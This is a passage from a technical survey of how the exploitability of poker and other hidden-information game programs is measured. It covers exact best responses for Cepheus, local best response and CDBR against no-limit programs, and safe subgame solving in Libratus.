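The 2011 measurements are another sign that an equilibrium of the abstract game is not the best choice for the real one. Polaris, Alberta's program for matches against professionals, included strategies that CFR had computed with altered payoffs to make them more aggressive. One was computed with a 7% bonus on every win. Its exploitability under the real payoffs was 227 mbb/h, compared with 235 for the unaltered strategy from an abstraction of the same size. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may hide some of the errors caused by the abstraction, but they did not establish why exploitability was lower.

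Exact calculation can also show where errors come from. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) describes an agent that learns an abstraction, which groups information sets, and a model of how the game proceeds, then plans a limited number of moves ahead. The study compares the exploitability of three strategies in the original game. The first comes from solving the real game tree with the learned grouping, which isolates errors in the grouping. The second comes from solving the whole game as the learned model generates it, which adds errors in the model. The third comes from the complete agent, which adds errors from the limited look-ahead. In the bidding game Oshi-Zumo, a suitable grouping caused no loss, although as many as 625 information sets can share one public situation.

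### Cepheus and the meaning of "essentially solved"

In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced Cepheus, a program that plays heads-up limit hold'em using a strategy computed with no abstraction beyond the symmetry between suits. They computed the strategy with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. The game had 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets after they merged equivalent hands, and the computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines, or 900 core-years. They then used the accelerated best-response method to measure the strategy's exploitability, which was 0.986 mbb/h.

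That result does not make the strategy an exact equilibrium, and the team called the game "essentially" solved. They used a statistical definition, under which a lifetime of play must be too short to show, with 95% confidence, that the strategy is imperfect. Bowling and colleagues imagine an opponent who knows the best response, never makes a mistake, and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. This comes to about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard error of

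5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb/h

A result at least 1.64 standard errors below its expected value occurs one time in 20. The threshold is therefore 1.64 × 0.64, or about 1.05 mbb/h, which the team rounds to 1. At 0.986 mbb/h, the perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over her lifetime, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. She would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind.

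The definition depends on how much luck the game involves. If the cards mattered less, the same exploitability would show up sooner and the threshold would be lower. The definition also describes how hard the flaw is to detect from results rather than the exploitability itself, which the best-response calculation measured without playing any hands.

The calculation also put narrow bounds on the game value. As dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/h against any opponent, so the game is worth at least that much to the dealer. It loses at most 89.7 mbb/h when the opponent is dealer, which gives the upper bound. The gap of about 2 mbb/h is Cepheus's NashConv. For any agent, the two best-response values bound the game value this way, and the gap shrinks to zero as the agent approaches equilibrium.

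Bowling and colleagues also played Cepheus against earlier programs for a million pairs of hands. The players swapped cards for the second hand of each pair to reduce the effect of luck.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
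| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

As in Kuhn poker, a match against an opponent close to equilibrium reveals little of how much a best response could win. The 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 program did, although it was 174 mbb/h more exploitable. In an ordinary match of 100,000 hands, the margin of error would be 31 mbb/h, which is larger than any of these losses.

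Exploitability can't be computed exactly for some players. An Alberta program from 2003 was too slow for the team to query at every information set. A tester also can't list a human player's action probabilities. Visitors who played Cepheus online were ranked by separate games to limit the role of luck. The best fifth lost 87 mbb/h to Cepheus, but their exploitability remains unknown.

### Exact benchmarks for learned agents

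A day on 72 processors is practical for one important strategy but not for thousands of experimental agents. No-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets, is too large for the calculation. Researchers who train neural networks by self-play have therefore mostly measured exact exploitability in very small games, especially Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets.

Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in games as small as Leduc is a poor predictor of success in large ones. An agent in Leduc meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn precise probabilities for them, whereas an agent in a large game has to play reasonably well in a vast number of situations it never met in training. In 2025, the team released software that computes exact exploitability for five larger games.

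| Game | Information sets (millions) | States (billions) | First mover's value | Best-response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 11 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 | 19.9 | 0.67 | 27 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 | 27.1 | 0.55 | 27 |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 6.1 | 19.1 | 1.00 | 47 |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 29.3 | 0.38 | 47 |

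In the board games, where moves are hidden, a player who tries an occupied cell has to choose another in the standard versions and loses the turn in the abrupt versions. The routine in the OpenSpiel library ran out of memory on all five games on a machine with 256 GB.

The new software saves memory by storing policies in sequence form. For every sequence of a player's own actions, it keeps the product of the probabilities the player's policy gives those actions. If x and y are these lists for the two players, the first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, where the matrix A contains the payoffs weighted by the probabilities of chance events. To test the second player's policy, the program computes Ay, which gives a value for each of the first player's sequences. It then works back through the first player's information sets, taking the maximum at each one and adding the values of the information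 sets that can follow each action. This is the recursive calculation from Kuhn poker in a more compact form. The program generates the entries of A as needed and never stores the matrix.

Rudolph and colleagues used this software for the 7,000 training runs mentioned earlier. They first tried 50 combinations of settings for each of the seven algorithms on each game, with three random seeds per combination, which took 5,250 runs. To avoid rewarding lucky runs, they then retrained the five best combinations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds each, which took another 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

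| Algorithm | Type | Exploitability compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | Policy gradient | Lowest overall, with little difference between the three |
| R-NaD | Regularised learning | Close to the lowest in a few cases, usually higher |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close to the lowest in a few cases, usually higher |
| PSRO | Best responses to mixtures of earlier policies | Mostly poor, with occasional success in standard Dark Hex |
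| ESCHER | CFR | Poor in every game |

In each of the four board games, at least half of the settings for PSRO gave an exploitability above 0.98, where 1 means that a best response wins every game from both seats. For the policy-gradient methods, the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards random play, was especially important. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average, but popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who relied on those defaults could easily have concluded that the methods themselves were unsuitable.

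The ranking applies to this training budget and these versions of the algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues tested only one representative each of fictitious play, PSRO and CFR, and preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. The best networks were also far from equilibrium. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, an MMD agent had an exploitability of about 0.14, measured with an approximate best response. A variant of CFR that stores separate probabilities for every information set reached 0.0004 after 512 iterations.

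For standard Dark Hex, the team found a simple proof that one strategy for the first mover is perfect. The strategy uses no randomness and earns an average of exactly 1, the maximum payoff, against an opponent who chooses every legal move with equal probability. This opponent could play any sequence of legal moves, so a single losing line would bring the average below 1. The strategy therefore wins against every opponent. The argument only works when a strategy can win every time, which rules out most games with hidden information.

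Later studies have used exact exploitability to measure smaller improvements. In 2026, Fan and Farina tested a training method called VRPO. Standard PPO estimates an action's value partly from the moves that happen to follow it. An equilibrium agent keeps randomizing its moves even after training, so these estimates stay noisy. VRPO reduces the noise by averaging over the moves that could follow. In mid-sized games, it lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with four tuned alternatives, including MMD and PPG. A difference of that size would be hard to establish from matches.

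*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the test to game-playing algorithms that language models help to discover. The study computes best responses by linear programming on the sequence form. The backward pass that Rudolph and colleagues use gives the same value for a best response to one fixed policy, in time proportional to the number of information sets.

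Very small games also remain common. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of hidden-information games designed to run on fast parallel hardware, reports exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker. Deep CFR, which replaces CFR's stored values with neural networks, came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker within 100 iterations but did poorly in Leduc. For the other six games, the study compares algorithms by their performance in play and does not measure exploitability.

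## Bounding exploitability from below with local search

No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so no program can search its full game tree. A tester can still find a lower bound on an agent's exploitability by playing a legal opponent against it and measuring how much the opponent wins. Local search chooses the opponent's actions during play. At each of the opponent's decisions, a program looks a short way ahead and uses the agent's action probabilities to evaluate the options.

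### Why any legal opponent gives a lower bound

A best response earns at least as much against the agent as any other legal policy. Suppose an opponent earns w₂ on average from seat 2 and w₁ from seat 1. Then

w₁ + w₂ ≤ u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂) = NashConv

Half of w₁ + w₂ is a lower bound on exploitability, so when poker players alternate seats, the opponent's average winnings per hand equal this bound.

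A win from one seat doesn't establish a flaw unless the tester knows the game value, since even a perfect player loses about 88 mbb/h to a perfect dealer in heads-up limit hold'em. The inequality concerns expected winnings, but the tester has only a sample of hands, so she can defend only the lower end of the confidence interval. If she tries several opponents, each gives a valid bound, and the largest is the most informative. One of the three opponents in *Mean-Field Diffuser* is a simple local search that looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest estimated value.

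If an opponent loses to the agent, the tester learns nothing about how exploitable the agent is. A loss of 500 shows only that exploitability is at least −500, when it is already known to be at least zero. The opponent may simply have played badly. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock is as exploitable as possible, yet it wins every game against an opponent who always plays scissors.

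### Local best response, line by line

Lisý and Bowling designed local best response (LBR) for no-limit poker. It plays ordinary hands against the agent and chooses its actions as follows.

1. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to each of the 1,225 two-card hands the agent could hold, given the two cards LBR can see. This distribution is called the agent's range.
2. After each of the agent's actions, it multiplies the probability of every hand by the probability that the agent would take that action with that hand. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent raises nine times as often with a pair of aces as with a seven and a two, a raise makes the aces nine times as likely relative to the other hand. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the exact range.
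3. When LBR has to act, it deals out every possible combination of the remaining public cards and calculates w, the probability that its own hand beats the agent's range at the end.
4. It calculates the value of calling. If the pot is P and a call costs c, the value is wP − (1 − w)c. Checking is the case where c is zero.
5. For each bet or raise of size b, it asks how often the agent would fold each hand. Averaged over the range, this gives f, the probability of a fold. LBR then removes the folded share of each hand from the range and calculates a new win probability, w′, against what is left. The value of the bet is fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + b) − (1 − w′)(c + b)].
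6. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero. Folding counts as zero because the chips already in the pot are lost either way.

Suppose the pot is 4, there is nothing to call, and LBR's hand wins 40% of the time. Checking is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. A bet of 4 would make the agent fold 60% of the time, and against the hands that stay in, LBR would win only 25% of the time. The bet is worth

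0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 4) = 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0

so LBR bets. It expects to lose money whenever the agent calls, so the bet is mostly a bluff. The profit comes from the hands that the agent folds. LBR would have won half of those showdowns anyway, but the bet wins the pot every time. If the agent folded less often, and the other numbers stayed the same, betting would stop being better than checking at a folding rate of 52%.

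Both values assume that nobody bets again after the current action. This is rarely true, since LBR repeats the calculation at its next turn and may well bet then. But LBR uses the values only to choose an action. The bound comes from the chips it actually wins, and because it plays a legal strategy, it can't win more on average than a best response would. A poor assumption therefore lowers the bound without making it invalid.

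### What LBR found in the competition programs

Lisý and Bowling first tested LBR against a player who always calls. The best response to this player is to wait for the last card and then go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this means betting 200 on half the hands and winning three quarters of those bets, for an average gain of 50 big blinds a hand. LBR won only 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet from the start, because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning rose above 50%, and later cards sometimes made it lose. When LBR had to check or call through the first two of the four betting rounds, it won 49 big blinds a hand.

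LBR next played four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in 2016, and the two Hyperborean programs were the University of Alberta's entries from 2013 and 2014. LBR played each deal from both seats. Its score each time was the average over all the cards the agent could have held after the same betting, which removes some of the luck. Together, the two techniques made the confidence intervals about 20% narrower.

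The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/h, with 95% margins of error between 47 and 163. "Late bets" means that LBR checked or called through the first two rounds. The 56 bet sizes are all-in and 55 multiples of the pot, from 0.05 to about 95.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes in all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
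| Late bets, pot or all-in | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Late bets, sizes the program itself uses | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – |
| Late bets, 56 sizes | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

The top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 mbb/h of each other. With the best setting for each program, LBR won more than 3,180 mbb/h from each of the four, at a confidence level of 97.5%. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/h, less than a quarter of what each program would lose to its worst-case opponent. Hyperborean 2013 lost more than 750 mbb/h even to an LBR that never bet and could use its knowledge of the program's range only to decide when to fold.

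LBR won eight times as much from Hyperborean 2013 when it waited as when it bet in every round. Lisý and Bowling attribute this to LBR being greedy. Early in a hand, it makes large bets before it has much information about the agent's cards, or it makes the agent fold before the pot has grown. When it waits, it can exploit the agent's later mistakes when the pot is larger. A tester who ran only the setting with the most options would have reported 619 mbb/h, a valid lower bound that greatly understates the agent's exploitability.

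Each program's abstraction used card buckets and only a few bet sizes. When LBR bets only those sizes, the program never has to interpret an unfamiliar bet, so its losses must have another cause. LBR still won over 4,700 mbb/h from both Hyperborean programs under this restriction, and adding other sizes raised the figure only for the 2013 version, by about 300. Since such programs had generally solved their abstract games well, Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the card buckets.

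They also call Act1 the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. That is plausible, but comparing two lower bounds cannot establish it, because a better search might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

### The program that beat LBR

The most instructive case is Full Cards, a program that uses no card buckets but can only fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all-in. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), the Full Cards strategy fills almost 2 terabytes and took about 14 CPU-years to compute, even with stacks cut to 100 big blinds.

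When LBR used the same four actions but bet only in the last two rounds, it lost 536 mbb/h to Full Cards. In this restricted game, Lisý and Bowling could also calculate a full best response, which wins 90 mbb/h. LBR therefore fell 626 mbb/h short of the best response, and its result did not show that the program was exploitable.

With 56 bet sizes, LBR won 2,403 mbb/h from the same program. Full Cards has no policy for a bet of twice the pot, for example, so it treats the bet as a size it does have a policy for. A player needs to win one time in three to justify calling a pot-sized bet, and two times in five to justify calling a bet of twice the pot. A program that treats the larger bet as the smaller one therefore calls with hands that are too weak, and LBR profits by making the larger bet with strong hands. With only five sizes (the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in),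 LBR still won 1,849 mbb/h.

Changing the bet sizes LBR could use turned its loss of 536 into a win of 2,403. A tester might reasonably have stopped after the loss, since the agent had no card abstraction and had won by a wide margin. A report that LBR failed is therefore of little use without a list of the actions LBR could take.

LBR can miss much of even a simple flaw when it has too few actions to choose from. Moravčík and colleagues ran it against a player who folds whenever she faces a bet and otherwise checks. When LBR could only fold or call, it won 250 mbb/h instead of 750. It won the small blind when the player folded immediately from that seat, but it could not make her fold the big blind because it could not bet.

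### DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games

DeepStack was built to avoid the weaknesses of abstraction. At each decision, it solves the next part of the game from the actual cards and pot instead of storing a strategy for the whole game, so it never has to translate an opponent's bet into a familiar size. A neural network estimates the values of positions beyond the point where the search stops. In a study with 33 professional players, DeepStack won 492 mbb/h over 44,852 hands.

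Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack with LBR in four settings. In one, LBR concentrated its bets on the flop, the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most heavily on its network. LBR lost in all four, by between 383 and 775 mbb/h. Changing the bet sizes DeepStack considered for its next action made no clear difference. LBR still lost more than 400 mbb/h whether DeepStack had fewer sizes or more.

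Two later agents that search during play were also tested against LBR, though in fewer settings. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, which learns its value network by self-play. *Student of Games* (2021) describes an agent of the same name that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. The table compares their results with those of Full Cards. The figures are LBR's winnings in mbb/h with 95% margins. ReBeL's margin is converted from its published standard deviation.

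| Agent | Fold and call only | Late bets, pot or all-in | Late bets, 56 sizes | 56 sizes on the flop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Cards | −424 ± 37 | −536 ± 87 | 2,403 ± 87 | 1,008 ± 68 |
| DeepStack | −428 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 | −775 ± 255 | −602 ± 214 |
| ReBeL | – | −881 ± 184 | – | – |
| Student of Games | −434 ± 9 | – | – | – |

ReBeL beat LBR by more than twice as much as DeepStack did in the same setting, but the margin partly measures how badly LBR's assumptions suit each opponent, so it doesn't show that ReBeL is less exploitable. Full Cards did as well against LBR as Student of Games in the only setting reported for Student of Games, and it also beat LBR comfortably in the only setting reported for ReBeL. Yet when LBR can use 56 bet sizes, Full Cards loses more than three times as much as it would by always folding. Full Cards played with smaller stacks, so the comparison is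 rough, but the LBR results for ReBeL and Student of Games can't rule out a flaw of that kind in either. ReBeL defends against unfamiliar bets by adding an unexpected bet size to its search before it replies, but the LBR test didn't measure how well this works.

Of the three, DeepStack has the most informative LBR results, because only DeepStack faced the settings that exposed Full Cards' weaknesses. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that DeepStack either is much less exploitable than the earlier programs or has flaws that only a more sophisticated search could find. Their theorem about DeepStack's exploitability doesn't settle which is true, because it assumes that the search considers every action, and the version that played considered only a few bet sizes.

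The exploitability of the later agents was also measured directly in smaller games. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* reports an exploitability of 0.024 for ReBeL in Liar's Dice with one six-sided die per player, compared with 0.002 for CFR run on the whole game for the same number of iterations. In a version of hold'em without betting in the first two rounds, ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game.

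The searches in *Student of Games* can also depend on one another. The paper therefore runs the search at every public situation in Leduc poker and on a small Scotland Yard map, with each search building on the earlier ones, and combines the results into a complete policy. It repeats this with 50 random seeds and reports the lowest, average and highest exploitability. If the lowest and highest are close, the choice of seed hardly matters and the figures are a good estimate of the agent's exploitability. Exploitability fell with more training and with longer searches.

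### Looking further ahead

LBR's weakest assumption is that all betting stops after its next action. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, replace this assumption with a value function, which estimates what each player would earn if both played optimally from a given point. Their method, continual depth-limited best response (CDBR), can also look several actions ahead and works for games other than poker.

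CDBR starts with the first few moves of the game. It holds the agent's policy fixed and finds the tester's most profitable policy against it, using the value function for the payoffs where those moves end. When play goes past that point, CDBR keeps the choices it has already made and solves the next few moves in the same way, until the game ends. The calculation is simpler than the one in a search agent like DeepStack, because CDBR knows the tested agent's policy and doesn't have to guard against any other.

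With an exact value function, CDBR's expected result is never below the game value. In the first part of the game, an equilibrium policy would achieve at least the game value whatever the agent does, and CDBR chooses the policy with the highest value. In the next part, the agent's real moves replace the optimal play that the value function assumed. The tester could do at least as well as before by responding with equilibrium play, so CDBR's expected result cannot fall. At the end of the game no estimates remain, so the expected result is the true average. If the value function or the calculation is slightly wrong, CDBR can fall below the game value, but only by an amount that depends on the accumulated errors.

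The game values cancel when summed over the seats, so an accurate CDBR can't return a misleading loss like LBR's −536 against Full Cards. Milec and colleagues tested both methods in Leduc poker against strategies from a small number of CFR iterations. Once the strategy had gone through 34 iterations, LBR no longer made a profit, and it did worse as the iterations continued. CDBR's result never fell below zero, though a result of zero doesn't show how much a best response would win.

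In small games, Milec and colleagues could compare CDBR with an exact best response against an opponent that chose its actions at random. The figures are percentages of the best response's gain. Goofspiel is a card game in which players bid for prizes.

| Method | Leduc poker | Goofspiel, 4 cards | Goofspiel, 5 cards | Goofspiel, 6 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable equilibrium policy | 32.6% | 77.1% | 50.4% | 45.9% |
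| CDBR, one action ahead | 74.4% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 90.7% |
| CDBR, three ahead | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CDBR, five ahead | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random players are easy to exploit because they make mistakes everywhere. Against other opponents, looking further ahead doesn't always help. A deeper search may find an early mistake, steer the game towards it, and miss a part of the game where the agent makes a much larger one. LBR has the same problem when it bets too early.

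Milec and colleagues tested a newer version of Slumbot in full no-limit hold'em, allowing CDBR and LBR only to fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. CDBR won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/h and LBR won 1,388 ± 150. An opponent that Timbers and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, with the same four actions, had won 1,259. Its margin of error is unknown, but the gap to CDBR is too large to be chance if that opponent played at least 50,000 hands. LBR had won 4,020 from the 2016 version, but the two LBR figures come from different strategies and settings, and waiting through the first two rounds no longer helped against the newer version. The newer Slumbot still loses more than twice as much to CDBR as it would by always folding, and its exploitability may be higher than this, since CDBR never tried other bet sizes.

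This matters beyond Slumbot because researchers often use Slumbot as a benchmark. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes an agent that chooses its bets from a continuous range. Trained by self-play on a single graphics processor, it played on par with the latest Slumbot. That is a good result for such modest hardware, but an agent that only draws with Slumbot has not exploited the weaknesses that CDBR found in an earlier version.

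CDBR needs one value function per game and can then respond immediately to any agent whose action probabilities the tester can look up. If she can't look them up, or has no good value function, she can train an opponent instead. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, offers this approach alongside LBR.

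## What was measured for Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus and Pluribus, two programs by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em. These wins don't prove that the programs can't be exploited, and the full game is too large for anyone to check that by exact calculation. In *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) support Libratus with a theorem about its search method, exact calculations in much smaller poker games, and match results. The evidence for Pluribus, which plays against five opponents, comes from matches.

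Outside testers would find it hard to add to this evidence. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for both programs but withheld the code because people play these games for money. Anyone who wanted to run LBR against Libratus, as Moravčík and colleagues did against DeepStack, would need the developers' help.

### How Libratus plays

Before the match, Libratus computed a strategy, called the blueprint, for an abstraction of the game. Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* puts the size of this abstraction at about 10¹² decision points. The blueprint treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds. It groups 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets in the third round, and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million in the fourth.

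During play, Libratus mostly follows the blueprint in the first two rounds and treats an unfamiliar bet as a nearby size that the blueprint covers. From the third round at the latest, it calculates a new strategy for the rest of the hand (the subgame) without using card buckets. It repeats the calculation whenever the opponent bets, using the exact bet size. This is called nested subgame solving. The blueprint still supplies an estimate of how much the opponent could expect to earn with each hand she might hold.

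A third component, the self-improver, ran mainly at night during the match. It selected three of the bet sizes the opponents had used most in the first round, taking into account how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It then computed responses to these bets and added the ones that were ready by morning to the blueprint.

### Why a program cannot solve a subgame in isolation

Unlike a chess program, a poker program has to consider how the current position arose, because the hands an opponent is likely to hold depend on what she would have done with other hands, and she can change how she plays those. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game called Coin Toss.

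The first player sees the result of a coin toss and can either sell the coin or play. If she sells, she wins 0.50 with heads and loses 0.50 with tails. If she plays, the second player guesses the result, and she loses 1 if he is right and wins 1 if he is wrong. His best strategy is to guess heads one time in four. Playing then earns her the same on average as selling, whether the coin is heads or tails, so she averages zero, which is the value of the game.

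Now suppose the second player has a flawed blueprint. He guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and gives up the remaining quarter, which counts as a wrong guess. The first player's best response is to sell on heads and play on tails, which earns her 0.50 in both cases.

The blueprint also contains a strategy for the first player, who plays 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. If she follows it, the coin is heads in 60% of the cases where she plays. A program that assumes she does and solves only the guessing stage will always guess heads. But she can deviate by always selling heads and playing tails, which earns her 0.50 and 1 respectively, an average of 0.75. This raises the second player's loss from 0.50 to 0.75, even though his guess was optimal for the probabilities the program assumed. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame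 solving.

Safe methods add a choice at the start of the subgame, where the first player can either enter or take a fixed payoff. The program sets this payoff to what she could earn in the subgame against the blueprint, which in Coin Toss is 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. The program then looks for a strategy that makes entering no better than taking the payoff, whichever way the coin landed. Guessing heads anywhere between 50% and 75% of the time meets this condition, and none of these strategies loses more than the blueprint. A method called Maxmargin picks 62.5%, which makes entering worth 0.25 less than the fixed payoff in both cases.

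The fixed payoffs can also be estimates of what she would earn against good play. If the estimates were perfect (0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails), the program would find the optimal strategy.

| How the second player chooses | Guesses heads | First player's best response earns |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin, payoffs from the blueprint | 62.5% | 0.375 |
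| Safe solving, perfect estimates | 25% | 0 |

Unsafe solving can fail even when the blueprint is perfect. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, prove this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player moves secretly before the second. If the first player's strategy is fixed as an equal mix of the three moves, every reply earns the second player zero on average, so the program may return "always rock", which loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper. Even so, they found that solving the end of the game this way clearly improved their poker program's results against the strongest programs of 2013.

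### What the theorem guarantees

Using estimates removes the guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm prove a different bound for a version of Maxmargin that uses estimates. If the estimates of what the opponent can earn are off by at most Δ for every hand in every subgame, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the least exploitable strategy the program could reach by changing its play only in those subgames.

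The factor of two comes from adding two possible errors. The ideal strategy may let the opponent earn up to Δ more than the estimate, so the program may have to accept a strategy that does the same. The estimate may also be up to Δ higher than what she would earn against the ideal strategy, so she could earn up to 2Δ more than she should.

Nobody knows Δ for the full game. Brown and Sandholm offer some evidence that it could be small, from a game that stops after the second betting round. They solved an abstraction only 0.02% the size of this game. Best responses win 112 mbb/h against the resulting strategy for one seat and 21 mbb/h against the strategy for the other, so the average exploitability is 66.5 mbb/h. The abstraction still estimated the value of the game at 35 mbb/h, close to the true value of 37. This evidence is limited because the game value is an average over all hands, so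 errors can cancel, while Δ is the largest error for any single hand.

The theorem also doesn't address weaknesses in the first two rounds, because the ideal strategy in the comparison keeps the blueprint's play there. When Libratus first reached the third round, it used unsafe solving once, because this often works well and needs less information computed in advance. Sandholm's description of the program's subgame solving in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* as "totally safe", meaning no worse than the blueprint, is therefore too strong for the version that played the match.

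### Exact figures from smaller games

To compare the methods, Brown and Sandholm used hold'em games that end after the second round (flop hold'em) or the third (turn hold'em) and allow only a few bet sizes. They solved each game with card buckets to obtain a blueprint, then applied each method at the start of the last round. They computed exploitability against an opponent who could distinguish every hand. The table lists some of the results in mbb/h.

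| Method | Small flop, 30,000 buckets | Large flop, 2,000 buckets | Large flop, 30,000 buckets | Turn, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 9.1 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolve | 5.4 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 4.3 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 4.1 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Estimates | 2.4 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
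| Estimates with two refinements | 2.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Resolve, the oldest of the safe methods, only ensures that the opponent does no better than she would against the blueprint. Reach-Maxmargin also considers what the opponent would have given up earlier in the hand to reach this point. If she could only get here with certain cards by making a costly mistake, the program can defend less against those cards and more against others. The method in the last row uses the same idea and also allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

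Unsafe solving did best in the small flop game and about as well as the best safe method in two of the other columns. In the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. It had worked well with only 2,000 buckets, so the more accurate blueprint led to the worse final strategy. The results in the other three cases gave no reason to expect this.

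Brown and Sandholm give figures ten times as large for the small flop game in the Science paper on Libratus (91.3 for the blueprint, for example). They don't explain the difference, but the ratios between methods are the same.

A second experiment measured how exploitable rounding bets makes a player. Players in this version of flop hold'em could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, but the tested player's strategy covered only 0.5 and 1. When the player rounded a 0.75-pot bet to one of those sizes, his exploitability was 1,465 mbb/h, which is more than he would lose by folding every hand. When he instead solved a new subgame after each such bet, his exploitability was 119 mbb/h with Reach-Maxmargin and 148 mbb/h with unsafe solving.

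The comparison between methods probably carries over to the full game. LBR won heavily against Full Cards by betting sizes that the program had to round, and nested solving removes that weakness from the point where Libratus starts to use it. The absolute figures don't carry over, because the full game has another betting round and thousands of possible bets, while the best responses in these experiments could use only the few sizes the small games allow. Libratus also still rounded bets in the first two rounds. It had many sizes to round to, so each error should have been small, but none of the experiments measured how much an opponent could gain from these errors in total.

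### The 2017 match as a test

Brown and Sandholm first tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the 2016 computer competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/h. It won by 18 ± 21 after they removed low-probability actions from its last two rounds. They note that this tends to help against programs that don't adapt, but makes a strategy more predictable and so more exploitable. They left this change out of the final version and used nested solving in those rounds. That version won by 63 ± 28.

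Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, four specialists in the two-player game, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days in January 2017. They split $200,000, with each receiving at least $20,000 and the rest of his share depending on how much better he did than the worst performer.

The match was in effect an informal search for a best response. The professionals compared notes and divided up different bet sizes to try. Every evening they received a record of that day's hands, including the cards Libratus had folded, which an ordinary opponent wouldn't see. They spent hours a day analysing the records with software and could bring in outside help. They could also think as long as they liked and look for clues in the program's timing, although Libratus was designed so that its timing didn't depend on its cards. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers dealt Libratus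 the same cards against one player that another player held against it.

Libratus won by 147 mbb/h, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and finished ahead of each of the four players. If the hands are independent, the p-value is 0.0002, which implies a standard error of roughly 40 mbb/h. Libratus was almost certainly the better player under these conditions.

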